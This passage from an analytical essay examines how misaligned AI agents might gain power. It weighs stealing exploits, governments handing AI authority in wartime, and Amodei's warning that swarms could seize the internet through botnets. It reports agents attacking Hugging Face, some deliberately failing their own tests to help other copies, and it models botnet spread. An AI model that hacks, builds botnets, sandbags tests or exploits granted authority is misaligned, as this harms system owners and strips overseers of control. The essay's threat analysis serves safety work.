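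A very capable system has even less reason to risk stealing a tool, because it can build its own in a day. A weak system has the most to gain but is also the least able to recognise bait. It could test a stolen exploit on a private copy of the target software, but the test would not show whether the owner of the real network had learned to look for that exploit.

This counter-reply is strong for secret tools but not for public ones, because downloading a program that thousands of people already have reveals little. It also fails if the system does not weigh risks in this way. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face deliberately risked failing their own tests to help the others, and a copy that does not mind being exposed may accept poor odds if the group might benefit.

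Owners could make theft less attractive by planting decoys among their real tools. This lowers w and raises b, and owners don't need to know whether the thief is a person or an AI. However, they have to keep a reliable record of which tools are real, and that record would be the most valuable thing to steal.

### Information and authority handed over in a conflict

A misaligned system avoids these dangers if its users give it authority. Kempkey and colleagues examine how war might lead people to give AI systems more authority. Most research on AI and war deals with great powers, but their paper covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers. One of their questions is whether these conflicts make people more likely to lose control of an advanced AI system.

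"Affordances" here means what people allow an AI system to see and do. A long war kills or exhausts officials and takes money away from ordinary administration, so a government might give AI systems intelligence, coordination and decision-making jobs that people used to do. If one of those systems were misaligned, access to military data would give it a more accurate picture of its situation, and the power to issue commands would help it pursue its aims. If it could also act without approval, people would take longer to notice warning signs.

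War might also make a failure harder to correct. Regulators may be unable to see what happens in a war zone, or to tell a malfunctioning AI from an enemy attack. Even if they identify the problem, there may be nobody who can legally and safely enter the building and switch the machine off. Kempkey and colleagues add that many AI systems serving different sides could cause failures by interacting, even if none is faulty by itself.

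They call loss of control the "most speculative" of the three dangers they study; the other two are escalation to a great-power war and catastrophic terrorism. Loss of control on this scale has not happened yet, so there is little direct evidence of how war affects it. They use a likelihood scale from British intelligence assessments to judge whether conflict would raise parts of the terrorism risk, but they don't apply it to loss of control because the result would look more precise than it was.

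The opposite could also happen at several steps in the argument. Commanders who fear losing a war may prefer a dependable weapon to a more sophisticated one that might fail. An army can keep a person in charge of each important decision. AI might improve a weak government's records and reduce corruption, and satellite images could make war zones easier to observe. The argument also holds only if smaller states or armed groups can obtain highly capable AI, and if safer systems are slower or less useful, since otherwise a government in a hurry would have no reason to give up safety.

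The paper's main text calls the pressure to deploy misaligned systems "plausible and likely", while its summary calls it "plausible but highly conditional". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, since the paper gives no case in which a wartime government knowingly accepted a less controllable AI system because a safer one was too slow.

Peacetime offers better evidence that rivalry between great powers encourages delegation. Help Net Security reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Emil Michael said of the strategy that "speed defines victory in the AI era". A plan to build such agents does not show how much authority they will have, and decision support may leave the decision with an officer. But fear of falling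 behind was enough to make the Pentagon want them, even without a collapsing administration.

The dilemma doesn't apply well to granted authority. A fairly weak system can use it, because the people and machines that follow its orders do the difficult work. Authority may still be useful to a very capable system, because people would resist the same orders from a system without it. Owners can control this asset more easily than any other, since they decide whether to grant it, but they would find it hard to withdraw in the middle of a war if nobody was left who could do the job.

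### Amodei's warning about swarms

In September 2026, Dario Amodei gave the most widely reported warning about misaligned agents. In *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) summarised it as a claim that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

Amodei's original statement is more conditional. After describing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, he imagines a swarm with greater abilities but a similar degree of misalignment. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to seize "the entire internet" by building a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control) that defenders could not easily remove. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without adequate safeguards.

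Amodei is describing what a swarm might be able to do between March and September 2027 if its developers have not made it better behaved. He does not estimate the probability that such a swarm will exist or attack, or show how he arrived at the dates or the cost. His position gives him unusual knowledge of unreleased models and a commercial interest in how governments regulate his competitors. Damage on that scale would exceed the $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues used for catastrophic harm, but it would not by itself mean millions of deaths.

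A simple model of a botnet shows what "the entire internet" would require. Suppose that a share v of all machines is vulnerable. Each hijacked machine tries to infect g others a day, chosen at random, and defenders clean a share c of the hijacked machines each day without repairing the flaw. The botnet settles at a share

I = v − c/g

of all machines, or dies out if that is below zero. If 30% of machines are vulnerable, g is 1 and defenders clean a tenth of the hijacked machines a day, it settles at 20%. It could never hold more than 30%, however quickly it spread. To take over nearly everything, the swarm would need working flaws in nearly every kind of machine.

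Ready-made exploits would help even a capable swarm here. If a stolen collection raised the share of vulnerable machines from 30% to 60% on the first day, the botnet would settle at 50%. A swarm that could find the same flaws itself would also reach 50%, but defenders might have begun repairs before it did. These numbers are invented, and some machines matter more than others. Controlling a few large network companies could cause far more disruption than controlling the same number of home routers.

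Amodei does not mention stockpiles, and his argument does not depend on them, because the agents he describes would find their own ways to break into systems, as those at OpenAI largely did. His warning therefore supports concern about misaligned agents in general more than it supports the claim that human conflict supplies them with weapons. It also implies that the middle stage will be short for hacking, since a swarm able to take over most of the internet by itself would have little use for an old exploit.

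Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws limiting how fast AI systems may improve their successors, but still rejected a complete pause. He also expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best defences against dangerous ones. Slower progress would give software owners more time to install fixes. But it would also prolong the stage at which stolen tools help AI systems most, so agencies and armies would need to use that time to secure or destroy the tools they have stored.
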